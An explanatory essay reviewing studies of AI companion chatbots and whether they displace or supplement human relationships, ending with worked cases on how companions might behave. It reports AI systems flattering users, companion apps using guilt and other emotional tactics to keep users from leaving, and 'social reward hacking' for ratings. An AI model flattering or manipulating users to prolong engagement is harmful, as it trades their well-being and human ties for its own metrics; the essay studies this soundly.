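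One reason may be that the strangers were about one standard deviation less judgmental than people had expected. Fear of judgment was among the strongest predictors of choosing AI. Someone who takes every embarrassing problem to a chatbot may therefore never learn that people would have been kinder than she feared.

The strangers did less well on emotional support. People who had wanted to talk to a human got less support from them than expected, while the chatbot exceeded expectations regardless of which partner people had wanted. But participants rated the chatbot conversation clearly better than the human one only if they had chosen AI. The human conversations were also five-minute text chats with strangers, so they are weak evidence of how a chatbot compares with an old friend.

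The same paper reports new results from the four-week OpenAI and MIT trial. Among participants assigned to discuss personal topics with ChatGPT, the share who would choose a human to talk to about personal issues fell from 83% to 72%, compared with a fall from 83% to 82% among those assigned non-personal topics. Because the researchers randomised the topics, this is good evidence that personal conversations with AI reduce people's stated preference for human confidants. But socialising did not differ significantly between the groups.

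### Apologies and agreement

Flattery from chatbots may also affect what people do after a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

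The researchers also had participants write open letters to the other person in the conflict. According to The Decoder, 75% apologised or admitted fault after talking to a non-sycophantic chatbot, compared with 50% after talking to a sycophantic one. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than rating one's willingness to apologise, but it is still quite different from apologising in person.

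Some of that gap may exist because the non-sycophantic chatbot helped, rather than because flattery did harm. In one example, it told a user that leaving out a sibling was unjustified and urged the user to consider the sibling's point of view. In an extra study of 1,099 people, the Oxford and Stanford team compared sycophantic replies with neutral ones, and flattery didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The gap and this finding both make sense if a chatbot that challenges people helps them apologise, while a neutral one does little more than a flattering one.

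Flattery might also lead users to look down on other people. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic chatbots raised people's opinions of themselves. In the three-week study, however, the sycophantic chatbot did not significantly change how people rated themselves compared with the average person or the people in their lives.

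### Imagined chatbots and expected loneliness

*Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) describes research by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria, published in *Psychology & Marketing*. The headline goes far beyond what they found. They asked 167 university students to imagine feeling lonely and talking to a chatbot. Half read about a highly empathetic chatbot, and half about one that gave generic replies.

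Students who read about the empathetic chatbot expected better mental health but a weaker connection to other people. Feeling close to the chatbot statistically explained both expectations. In a second experiment with 350 students, both effects were larger when students imagined the chatbot sitting beside them in augmented reality, which overlays digital images on a view of the real world.

These experiments measured what students think a chatbot would do to them. The students may have been repeating a common belief about technology, and the researchers didn't measure any real friendship before or after the students used a chatbot. The experiments therefore add almost nothing to the evidence that companions damage relationships.

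The team also analysed online comments by real users. Some said they preferred the easy attention of a chatbot to the company of friends, which sounds like a changed standard. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, quotes another user whose complaint was about time rather than friends: "I am hardly left with any time to talk to my friends." Comments like these show that both complaints exist, but not how common either is.

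### Can people practise on a chatbot?

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, tested whether people can learn to comfort others by practising on a chatbot. They asked 968 Americans to have three four-minute conversations each, supporting a chatbot that played someone in trouble, for example after losing a job or a relative. Some participants received coaching between conversations and others didn't.

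Another AI model scored the participants' replies. Participants gained points for asking questions, acknowledging feelings and showing that they understood. They lost points for giving unwanted advice, talking about themselves or brushing feelings aside. The table shows how many participants changed by more than measurement error would explain.

| Coaching between conversations | Improved | Got worse |
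|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Two short videos | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| Personal feedback from an AI coach | 21.6% | 0.4% |
| Videos and AI feedback | 26.3% | 0.4% |

Practice without feedback barely helped, at least over three short conversations. This weakens the idea that ordinary companion use trains people for friendship, because companions rarely tell users when they have interrupted or missed the point. Participants in this experiment also had to comfort someone, whereas a companion mostly comforts its user, which doesn't necessarily make the user a better listener.

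Even the coached participants demonstrated their new skill only with a chatbot, minutes after the lesson. Independent human raters tended to find the higher-scoring conversations more empathetic, so the scores reflect something people value. But Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether participants were better at comforting a friend the following week.

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) also suggests that feedback has to make people think about what they said. Over five weeks, students rated their practice sessions about 1.3 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they got AI feedback and reflected on particular things they had said. AI feedback with only a general reflection made almost no difference to the ratings. The ratings came from just 91 sessions, and students may find a session useful without improving their skills.

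### Autistic and socially anxious people

Practice could matter more for people who find conversation hard. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, a review of randomised trials, reports that AI empathy training by Koegel and colleagues significantly improved the empathetic responses of autistic adolescents and adults. This would improve their friendships only if the gains carried over outside training.

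Carrying skills into everyday life is a problem for training with people too. *Supporting the Conversational Behavior of Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorders* tested conversation training without AI, but measured the results only in conversations with an adult trained in special education. When a teenager hesitated, the adult waited with an encouraging expression. Classmates may not do that, so the researchers recommended gradually removing such help and adding conversations with peers. A chatbot is even more patient than the adult, so moving from a chatbot to a classmate could be harder.

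Machines may work best as an addition to human teaching. *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes a trial that randomly assigned 73 autistic children to a behavioural therapy, the same therapy with a robot, or standard treatment. Social communication improved most in the group that had therapy with the robot. Those children still had a therapist, so the result isn't evidence that the robot alone would have worked as well.

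Some tools help during real conversations instead of beforehand. In *Using natural language processing to support digital communication*, Algahtani (2026) gave 16 autistic people aged 15 to 28 a tool that provided feedback on the tone and intent of messages as they typed. They used it for eight weeks, including with non-autistic partners. Ratings of how clearly they communicated rose from 3.12 to 3.89, and their anxiety fell by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale.

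This small feasibility study compared participants with themselves, so growing familiarity with their partners could explain some of the change. Clearer messages while the tool is on also don't show that people have learned to write them unaided. That may not matter much for someone who can keep using the tool, since the conversations are still with people.

*SpeakSoftly* (2026) takes a similar approach with couples. In a four-week phase, partners opened the tool whenever they felt a conflict starting. The researchers analysed only people who used it in three conflicts, once in each of its three modes. Couples who found it annoying in the middle of an argument, or were too angry to open it, would be less likely to reach three, so the results could make the tool look better than it would be for most couples.

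The most hopeful evidence on social anxiety comes from a study of Replika. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports that after one, three and five months, people who had used Replika were less lonely, less socially anxious and more confident in their social abilities than a comparison group. However, teachers were also encouraged to communicate more with participants, which may have contributed to the difference. Greater confidence may lead people to start more conversations, but it doesn't necessarily mean those conversations go better.

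There is fair evidence that people can learn specific skills from a chatbot that gives feedback, but little that these gains last in unaided conversations with friends. None of this evidence suggests that people pick up such skills just by chatting with a companion.

### Do social skills decay?

Some people fear that relying on AI will make people worse at dealing with each other. Moore-Colyer, in *AI for breakup texts*, worries about "a breakdown in certain social skills". Myra Cheng, who led the research on apologies, told him that AI makes it easy to avoid friction with other people, though such friction can be productive for relationships.

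A claim that companions erode social skills needs the same kind of evidence as a claim that they improve them. Researchers would have to show that people who use companions become worse at listening, disagreeing or making up than they would otherwise be. No published study seems to have measured this over months of companion use. The experiments on apologies come closest, but they measured willingness rather than ability, and a chatbot that tells people they were right can make them less willing to apologise without making them less able to.

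The theory also depends on displacement, since skills can fade through disuse only if people use them less. Most companion users still talk to colleagues, relatives and shop assistants every day. The ChatGPT deactivation experiment suggests that AI can remove some of this practice, since people saw more of each other when they gave up ChatGPT. But the effect was modest, and having slightly fewer conversations probably won't make an adult with decades of experience forget how to hold one. Particular skills might be more vulnerable. Someone who sees many friends but has AI write all her difficult messages still gets little practice at writing them.

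A single experiment could test whether companions improve people's social skills or erode them. Researchers could randomly assign people to several months with a flattering companion, a companion that coaches them, or no companion, and then have them settle a disagreement with someone who doesn't know which group they were in. They could also ask participants' friends, before and after those months, how well the participants listen. The disagreement test could be modelled on *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), in which participants discussed a topic with a chatbot for five minutes, then worked towards a consensus with a real person who disagreed with them. That person was in on the experiment but didn't know how the chatbot had behaved.

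## Who gains and who loses?

Companions could help some people's social lives and harm others', and researchers have two theories about who would gain most. One, which *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) calls relational compensation, is that people who lack company use a companion to fill the gap, so isolated people should gain most. They also have little human contact to lose. The rival theory is that the "rich get richer", so people with many friends should gain most because they can use a companion to support those friendships. For example, they can rehearse a difficult conversation with a companion before having it, or calm down with one before calling a friend.

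People with little social contact are still at risk from displacement, because even a small loss may be most of what they have. An isolated man could also miss out on friends he would otherwise have made, and counting his current contacts would not show that loss.

### Character.AI users with few confidants

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026, tested both theories. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its chatbots. Of those adults, 237 also donated their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages in total. Participants reported how many relatives and how many friends they could talk to about private matters, and answered six questions about their well-being.

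People with fewer confidants were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Overall, 12% of participants named companionship as their main purpose, and this share was about 3 percentage points higher for each standard deviation fewer confidants. People with fewer confidants were also more willing to tell chatbots personal things, but they didn't use chatbots more intensively. Single people were 5 percentage points less likely than people with partners to name companionship, which is the opposite of what one would expect if people used chatbots to make up for missing relationships.

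People who named companionship as their main purpose for using chatbots scored 0.48 points lower on well-being, apparently on a seven-point scale, than others who used chatbots just as intensively. The gap was 0.22 points when the researchers adjusted for the number of confidants instead of intensity. A broader measure counted anyone who described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". About half of participants did, and they scored 0.32 points lower than the rest after adjusting for intensity.

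The gap in well-being between people who mainly wanted companionship and other users was wider among those who disclosed more. Each additional standard deviation (SD) of self-disclosure was associated with well-being 0.30 points lower among people who mainly wanted companionship and 0.08 points higher among other users. The gap was also wider among intensive users, because each additional SD of intensity was associated with well-being 0.30 points higher among other users, while heavy and light companionship users had about the same well-being. Neither pattern was clear when the researchers identified companionship use from people's own descriptions.

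### Did people with few confidants fare worse?

Stanford HAI reported that intense chatbot use was associated with poor well-being among people with small social networks. The paper's estimates suggest the opposite. The table shows the well-being they predict, in points relative to a person with average chatbot use and an average number of confidants. "Few" and "light" mean one standard deviation below average, and "many" and "heavy" mean one standard deviation above.

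| | Light chatbot use | Heavy chatbot use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few confidants | −0.87 | −0.15 | +0.72 |
| Many confidants | +0.37 | +0.65 | +0.28 |

People with few confidants had lower well-being however much they used chatbots. Among them, heavy users had higher well-being than light users, and this difference was larger than among people with many confidants. This fits the idea that chatbots help make up for a lack of confidants. The researchers suggested a less favourable interpretation, that heavy use may weaken the benefits of having friends. The data fit both interpretations equally well. The measure of intensity also includes how proud people are to say they use chatbots, so happier people may score higher simply because they are prouder.

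The study's results on companionship don't favour either theory. The gap in well-being between people who mainly wanted companionship and other users was an estimated 0.07 points wider for each standard deviation fewer confidants (95% interval −0.14 to 0.28). For people with few confidants, the gap would more than double at the top of that range and mostly disappear at the bottom. The researchers reported a further test that seemed to rule out any meaningful difference, but it appears to have measured the difference relative to the whole sample. Only about one person in eight in that sample mainly wanted companionship, so the test could have missed a large difference among those people.

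Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", but a one-time survey can't show that AI made them lonelier. Among the chats in which people disclosed the most, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People with such troubles would probably report low well-being whether or not they used Character.AI, and following users for a year has not settled whether the low well-being or the chatbot use came first.

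Two features of the survey make the theories even harder to test. Everyone in it used Character.AI, so it can't show whether isolated people are better off with a chatbot than without one. According to the study's supplement, the answer that counted as companionship also included "using chatbots to strengthen social interactions with other people", so some people in the companionship group may have been using chatbots to improve their friendships.

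### The argument about inequality

Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, researchers in Singapore, defend the rich-get-richer theory in *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, published in September 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), they argue that people with strong family ties and friendships tend to use companions as an extra, for instance to manage stress until a friend is free. People who are lonely, or who can't easily get mental health care, are more likely to use them as a substitute for human connection, so they get less practice with people and their social skills decline. The researchers call this "social deskilling". The paper is a framework built on earlier studies and contains no new trial.

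The Character.AI survey partly supports the claim that isolated people are more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. The claims that users' social skills decline and that chatbots offer useful practice have much less support. No study seems to have measured such a decline in companion users, and practice with a chatbot barely helped people unless they got feedback.

Much of the argument also depends on what "substitute" means. SmarterArticles cites the 30 students who said Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide, and argues that the chatbot was giving them support that no human in their lives was giving. If so, it didn't displace anyone. A companion displaces human support only if the person would otherwise have received some, perhaps by finally telling a sister how bad things were. For isolated people, that depends on how likely they were to find someone without the companion,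 which nobody has measured.

Companions could also increase inequality without making anyone worse off. If well-connected users gained 0.3 SD in well-being and isolated users gained 0.1 SD, the gap between them would grow, but taking companions away would hurt both groups. If isolated users instead lost 0.1 SD, taking companions away would help them. The researchers in Singapore fear harm to isolated people, so a growing gap alone wouldn't prove them right.

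In Pittsburgh, extraverts and people with more social support seemed to gain the most from the early internet. SmarterArticles compares AI companions with the early internet and predicts a sharper divide this time, because a lonely person in a 1990s chatroom was at least meeting other people. But well-connected people may gain less from a companion than they did from the internet, because a companion doesn't put them in touch with their friends.

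### Seven profiles of users

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, used an algorithm to sort 404 regular users of companion chatbots into seven profiles based on similarities in personality, social life and chatbot habits. Signs of problematic use include losing control over one's use or feeling low when the chatbot is unavailable. The last three columns show how many standard deviations each group's average is above or below the average for all users.

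| Profile | Share of users | Session length | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23% | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18% | +0.7 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Lonely light users | 15% | +0.1 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Lonely moderate users | 14% | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| AI-wary light users | 12% | −0.3 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 11% | −0.5 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
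| Disengaged light users | 8% | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 |

Liu and colleagues were most struck by the contrast between two groups with high levels of problematic use, fulfilled dependent users and lonely moderate users. The fulfilled dependent users had adequate social connections, were less lonely than average and said that chatbots had improved their dealings with people. The lonely moderate users socialised little and preferred chatbots to people. The researchers concluded that similar habits can lead to very different outcomes depending on the person.

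That may be true, but this was a one-time survey, and the same contrast would appear even if chatbots had no effect on either group. People with friends would still be less lonely than people without them, and some people in each group would still be attached to a chatbot.

The profiles are also less distinct than their names suggest. One check on such groupings is the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when people are much closer to their own group than to any other and is about 0 when they are equally close to two groups. The score for these profiles was −0.04. The groups did differ significantly in loneliness and problematic use, but an algorithm that sorts people by such traits will produce groups that differ in them. The names can also be misleading, since the "lonely light users" had longer sessions than the "lonely moderate users". The profiles usefully describe the variety among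 users, but an app that used them to decide who needs protection would often put people in the wrong group.

### Teenagers

In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of more than 1,000 teenagers, over 70% had used an AI companion, about half used one regularly, and 33% used AI for social interaction or relationships, according to The Express Tribune (2025). Zhang and colleagues, citing the same survey, define regular use as at least a few times a month, and using a companion a few times a month would take up little of a teenager's time. Child Magazines' *How do teens really use AI companions?* reports that three in ten American teenagers used AI daily in 2026, but that companionship accounts for a surprisingly small share of why young people use it.

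In a review of AI companions and young men, the American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) finds that the risk seems concentrated in heavy users, who are often vulnerable and isolated.

AI companions could affect teenagers less than adults, because school puts most teenagers among other people for hours a day and a companion can't take that time away. But the effects could also be larger, because teenagers are still learning what to expect of friends. Ganesh Nair, an 18-year-old quoted by The Express Tribune, said, "When you're talking to AI, you are always right." A 13-year-old who hears constant agreement from a chatbot has much less experience of friendship to compare it with than an adult does. A child that age who misses a year of making friends may also find it harder to join a group later.

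The evidence can't yet show which of these matters more. Participants in the trials of companions were adults or university students, and no published study seems to have tracked teenagers' friendships from before the teenagers started using a companion.

Schools would be a good place to study how AI companions affect friendships. Researchers could ask everyone in a year group each term to name their friends and say how much they used companions. If a boy started using one in October, researchers could check whether fewer classmates named him as a friend in March than they would have expected from his position in September. They wouldn't have to rely on his own view of his social life, which the companion might have changed. A drop could still have another cause, such as a falling-out in November.

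### Older adults

Older people may have more to gain from an AI companion, because bereavement and poor mobility can cut them off from company in ways that are hard to reverse. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. After adjustment for health, household and digital circumstances, the 168 who used AI for companionship scored 1.2 points lower for loneliness than the others, on a short scale that usually runs from 3 to 9.

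The difference was largest among people with the weakest human ties, as the gap-filling theory predicts. It was 1.6 points for someone at the lower quartile of connectedness and 0.7 points for someone at the upper quartile. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, because a well-connected person who already scores close to 3 has little room to become less lonely.

This is consistent with the Character.AI study because the two studies made different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared people who used AI for companionship with people who didn't, whereas the American researchers compared Character.AI users with each other. Among the companionship users in Chen and colleagues' study, those who depended more on AI emotionally were lonelier, and each extra point on the dependence scale was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness.

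The survey can't rule out displacement, partly because the researchers compared users with non-users whose human ties were equally strong. If a widow stopped calling two friends after taking up a chatbot, the analysis would compare her with non-users who have as few ties as she has now, rather than with people who still have the ties she gave up. It would therefore miss any loneliness caused by losing those friends. The sample also wasn't random, and older people who can set up a chatbot and enjoy using it may be less lonely for reasons the researchers didn't adjust for.

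Trials would help, but they need to measure people's contact with others as well as their loneliness. Chen and colleagues cite a review of conversational agents for older people that found encouraging results but wide variation in study design. Research cited by Liu and colleagues suggests that artificial companions can reduce loneliness by prompting social interaction and reminding people about social activities, as well as by providing company. A trial could test this with a product such as ElliQ, a tabletop robot for older people. If the robot reminds a man to ring his daughter and he does, it has stimulated human contact, which a trial that measured only loneliness would miss.

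A daughter may call her elderly father less often once she knows he has an AI companion, even if he would like to hear from her as much as ever. A trial should therefore count the calls and visits an older person receives as well as those they make. It should also report who funded it, because a manufacturer has much to gain if the trial finds that its product reduces loneliness, and little reason to count visits.

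### When the average is zero

An average effect near zero can mean that companions do nothing, or that they help some people and harm others. Suppose that 1,000 people start using a companion, and that each would otherwise spend 35 minutes a day socialising, the American average. If the companion leads 800 of them to spend 5 more minutes a day with people and the other 200 to spend 20 fewer, the average change is zero.

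| Group | People | Change per person | Total change | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain a little | 800 | +5 minutes | +4,000 minutes | 40 |
| Lose a lot | 200 | −20 minutes | −4,000 minutes | 15 |
| All users | 1,000 | 0 on average | 0 | 35 on average |

A perfect trial of 1,000 people could correctly find that AI companions have no average effect on human contact, even if 200 people each lost 20 minutes with others, more than half their total, while the other 800 each gained 5 minutes. Few people would call that result neutral, because losing most of one's company probably does more harm than a slight increase does good.

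Researchers couldn't find the 200 by looking at individuals, since someone whose socialising fell by 20 minutes might have changed jobs. Checking whether contact varied more in the companion group than in the comparison group would barely help. If people's socialising normally has a standard deviation of 40 minutes, these opposite effects would raise that figure only to about 41, as long as they are unrelated to how sociable people were beforehand.

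A better approach is to predict before the trial who might lose contact and test that group separately. If the 200 were exactly the people with the fewest confidants, a trial with about 250 people each in the companion and comparison groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a different effect on them than on everyone else. Real predictions would be less accurate. If only half of the people with few confidants lost contact, and the others who lost contact were spread among everyone else, the trial would need about 1,800 people per group for the same chance.

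Liu and colleagues found no clear link between longer chatbot sessions and loneliness overall. But longer sessions went with slightly more loneliness among people who especially enjoyed the company of someone close to them, and not among those who enjoyed it less. This suggests that people with a valued relationship have more to lose, contrary to the rich-get-richer theory. The difference was barely statistically significant in an analysis that tested many factors, so it may well be due to chance.

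Testing many groups after a trial ends is likely to produce flukes. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Researchers should therefore choose one or two groups beforehand, and the number of confidants is an obvious choice because both theories make predictions about it. They should also ask about confidants before anyone starts using the companion, because otherwise people who lost confidants because of it will look as if they had few to begin with.

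## How should a companion behave under each answer?

Suppose a trial finds that companions cost people some of their time with each other. A developer still wouldn't know what to build. Gyms also take time from friends, and nobody thinks a treadmill should urge its user to phone her sister. Getting from the finding to a norm takes an argument such as this one:

1. When a companion answers a goodbye with a tempting question, users stay longer and see less of other people.
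2. The contact they lose is worth more than the extra conversation.
3. Developers shouldn't build companions that leave users worse off.
4. So a companion shouldn't answer a goodbye with a tempting question.

A trial can test whether a companion's tempting questions reduce the time a user spends with people, but not whether that time was worth more than the conversation. That judgement depends on what one values. Someone who cares only about well-being would ask whether the user ends up happier, while someone who cares most about people's own choices would ask whether she wanted to see less of her friends. Someone who values human relationships for their own sake may regret the loss even if the user chose it and is happier.

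The philosopher Valerie Tiberius takes a view of this last kind in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* She thinks an ideal friendship requires two people who care about each other for their own sake, which chatbots can't do, at least for now. She thinks they can still be fun or useful, but that a world where they replaced human relationships would be a dystopia. Munn and Weijers (2023) say in *Can we be friends with AI?* that friendship requires only that most interactions are rewarding and that each side has positive intentions towards the other, which a program could have without feelings. They conclude that nobody has a moral responsibility to discourage friendships with AI.

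But Munn and Weijers also say these friendships are valuable to the degree that they "do not replace or deter more valuable relationships". So people who disagree about whether a chatbot can be a friend can still agree that displacement is bad when it weakens a more valuable relationship.

### When the companion changes what the user wants

Developers can't avoid these judgements by building whatever users like, because a companion that talks to someone every day can change what she likes. For this reason, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues against treating people's preferences as fixed and making AI satisfy them, as developers usually do. It proposes socioaffective alignment, which means aligning AI with people's goals while taking into account how people and AI influence each other.

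One worry is "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to earn short-term rewards, such as longer chats or higher ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. For example, a companion trained on ratings might learn to flatter its user. She gets used to the flattery and rates the companion higher, and the developer takes those ratings as proof that she wanted flattery all along.

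Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas: how to weigh a user's present wishes against her future ones, how she can make her own choices while the AI is shaping them, and how to balance AI companionship with human connection. They don't resolve these dilemmas, so their framework isn't enough to determine how a companion should behave. But it does give a reason not to judge a companion only by how satisfied people are after a chat.

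### If companions displace human contact

How a companion should behave depends on how it displaces human relationships. If companions do so mainly by taking up time, they should make it easy to stop, but many make it harder. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how popular companion apps responded to 1,200 farewells. In 37% of cases, the app used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or the offer of a selfie. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, although the baseline was low because people write very little after saying goodbye.

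A companion should also let conversations end naturally. Unlike a friend, it never has to leave, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) includes the lack of natural endpoints among the traits it considers potentially harmful. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) points out that loving partners don't add a follow-up question every time they speak, so a companion could answer without adding one.

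Saving time may not be enough, though. In the ChatGPT deactivation experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked people who had given up AI how their social lives had changed. Participants credited free time or fewer distractions in only 9.2% of responses, while they described seeking out more interaction in 18.8%.

If companions displace relationships by raising people's expectations of their friends, companions should flatter less and disagree honestly. When a user complains that her friend only half listened, the companion could point out that the friend had just finished a ten-hour shift, and that listening takes a chatbot no effort.

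If the problem is that people have fewer occasions to help each other, the companion should sometimes suggest a person who could help. If someone wants to make her late grandmother's soup, the companion could give her a recipe and mention that her aunt might remember the original. Withholding the recipe would only send her to a search engine. Such suggestions work best when the other person knows something the chatbot doesn't, and a user who got one with every question would soon ignore them all. The deactivation experiment gives this approach some indirect support, since people who gave up AI also felt 0.10 SD more supported by others.

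The hardest case is a companion that satisfies the need for company. The psychologist Bloom (2025), in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem*, compares loneliness to hunger, as a signal that pushes people to text a friend or turn up for brunch. If ten minutes with a chatbot turns off that signal, a suggestion at the end of the chat to call someone will come too late. The companion would have to make it when the user first says he is lonely. That is also when he most wants comfort, so this norm does the most harm if the theory behind it is wrong.

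One trial tested an app that encourages users to connect with other people. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American students to six weeks with or without Flourish, a well-being app whose chatbot suggests activities such as complimenting someone. Loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster among students with the app, who also felt a slightly stronger sense of belonging.

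This shows little more than that a chatbot can point people towards others without making them lonelier. The app also offered journaling and mindfulness exercises, so the social suggestions may have contributed nothing. The comparison group had no substitute activity, and the researchers didn't report how much students saw of each other. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third owns shares in it.

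Poonsiriwong and colleagues go further and argue that all companions should be "bridges, not destinations", preparing users for human relationships instead of meeting their social needs. They reason that a chatbot can't offer real reciprocity or vulnerability. Even if that is true, the norm makes sense only for users who have people they could form relationships with.

### If companions supplement human contact

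If companions supplement human contact, constantly redirecting users to other people harms them, because it interrupts something that helps them and gives them nothing in return. This assumes that comfort is worth having even if it doesn't lead to friendship.

Many users describe their companions as a supplement to human relationships. In interviews for *Digital Companionship* (2025), 14 of 15 Replika users named needs that their companions could meet but people often couldn't meet consistently. *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) argues that robots can "complement and enhance" friendships between people. The interviews show what users believe and the argument shows what is possible, but neither can show that the users' human contact was unaffected.

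Under this answer, warmth, memory and a stable character are benefits. A companion that remembers a user's bad knee and his daughter's exams can give better support than one that forgets each conversation. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers who rely too much on companions, recommends letting users decide what the chatbot remembers and giving them clear ways to delete those memories. It also warns that a stable personality can intensify attachment.

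Attachment to a companion does less harm if it doesn't reduce human contact, but it makes losing the companion worse. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) asks whether a companion can sustain the norms of a personal relationship when a company controls it. Replika's users learned in 2023 that an update could change their companions overnight. A developer who thinks companions are good for people therefore has a particular duty to warn users before changing one and to let them keep their records.

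Honesty still matters if companions supplement human contact. A flattering companion can make someone less willing to apologise to her brother even if she sees him as often as before. Combining warmth with honesty may be difficult, because the warmer chatbots in the four-week trial were also more sycophantic. Neither warmth nor memory improved emotional or social health in that trial, so the main argument for them is that they comfort people in the moment.

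### If it depends on the user

If companions displace human contact for some users and supplement it for others, a companion has to identify which kind of user it is talking to. This would require data on whom the user sees, how often, and whether the user has started cancelling plans. Collecting that data would create a detailed record of the user's private life and of the lives of friends who never agreed to it.

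The companion would also make mistakes. *Why Are We Lonely?* (2026) tested how well GPT-5 could judge loneliness from Reddit posts. The model's overall accuracy was 76% for posts by caregivers and 80% for posts by others, but only 62% and 47%, respectively, on the label for non-lonely posts. Judging whether someone has friends to lose is probably even harder, since people can be lonely in a large family or content with one friend.

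A companion that identified isolated users with 80% accuracy would still make many mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users have nobody to turn to, and the companion classifies 80% of each group correctly. It would recognise 80 of the 100 isolated people, but would also treat 180 of the other 900 as isolated. If it stopped encouraging these 260 people to see friends, more than two thirds of them (180) would have friends to see.

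How sure the companion should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a user has people to turn to, b the benefit of steering her towards them if she does, and c the harm of steering her if she doesn't. Steering does more good than harm on average when:

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c ÷ (b + c)

If steering users toward other people harms those who have no one three times as much as it benefits those who have someone, the companion should steer only users who are more than 75% likely to have someone. Nobody has measured the harm or the benefit, but a gentle suggestion does little harm, so the companion needs much less certainty to make one than to refuse to keep talking.

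A companion could ask new users whether they would like it to suggest people they might talk to, and ask again every few months. Asking is simpler than guessing, intrudes less on their privacy, and leaves the decision to them. But the users who are withdrawing most may be the most likely to say no.

### A cancelled dinner

Daniel is due to meet his friend Amir at seven for a two-hour dinner. At half past six, after an hour of chatting with his AI companion, he tells it he would rather stay in and talk, and asks for help writing an excuse. If he cancels and chats for another hour, he loses two hours with Amir for one more hour with the companion, a displacement ratio of 2.

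If companions generally displace human contact, this is how it happens, and the companion should make it easy for him to go to dinner with Amir. It could say that they can continue the conversation tomorrow and ask why he is reluctant to go. If he says that Amir is dull compared with the chatbot, it shouldn't agree. If an hour of chatting has already met his need for company, it would have been best for the companion to mention dinner earlier, at half past five.

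If companions generally supplement human contact, Daniel's request matters less. He may be so tired that he would have cancelled anyway to watch television, or he may go out more on other nights because the companion has cheered him up. The companion can take him at his word and help him write to Amir. But it should still encourage an honest message instead of an invented illness, because Amir has an interest in the truth too.

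If the effect depends on the user, the companion needs to know whether this is Daniel's first cancellation or his fourth this month, and why he wants to cancel. He might be anxious about seeing a friend whose company he usually enjoys, or he might be trying to stop drinking while Amir always orders wine. The companion would learn more by asking him one question about why he is hesitating than by guessing from his earlier chats.

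Under all three answers, the companion can offer to suggest another date in Daniel's message. It shouldn't say how glad it is that Daniel is staying. Refusing to help would achieve little, since Daniel can write to Amir himself. Amir loses a dinner too, and a developer who considers only the user's well-being will miss that loss.

### A widower with no one to call

Arthur is 84 and housebound. He has outlived his wife and his friends, and he talks to a companion for three hours a day. He has no human contact now, so he cannot lose the 45 minutes of it a day that an average displacement ratio of 0.25 would imply. The companion can displace only contact he might have had in future, for instance with a neighbour or a volunteer visitor.

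So even if companions usually displace contact, most of the norms that suit Daniel wouldn't help Arthur. Ending the chat early would leave him with an empty evening, and telling him to call a friend would remind him that his friends are dead. The companion should instead suggest something specific, such as a telephone group for older people, and offer to help him join.

If companions supplement human contact, Arthur is the person they help most. Bloom argues that for some old or cognitively impaired people, loneliness is a signal they can't act on. It causes them needless suffering, so he thinks comforting them is humane. In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), he describes an 80-year-old with dementia whom nobody visits. A chatbot would talk to her for hours, even if she repeated herself. Munn and Weijers discuss a housebound person, who could have an AI friend without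 the awkwardness of explaining why he can't go out.

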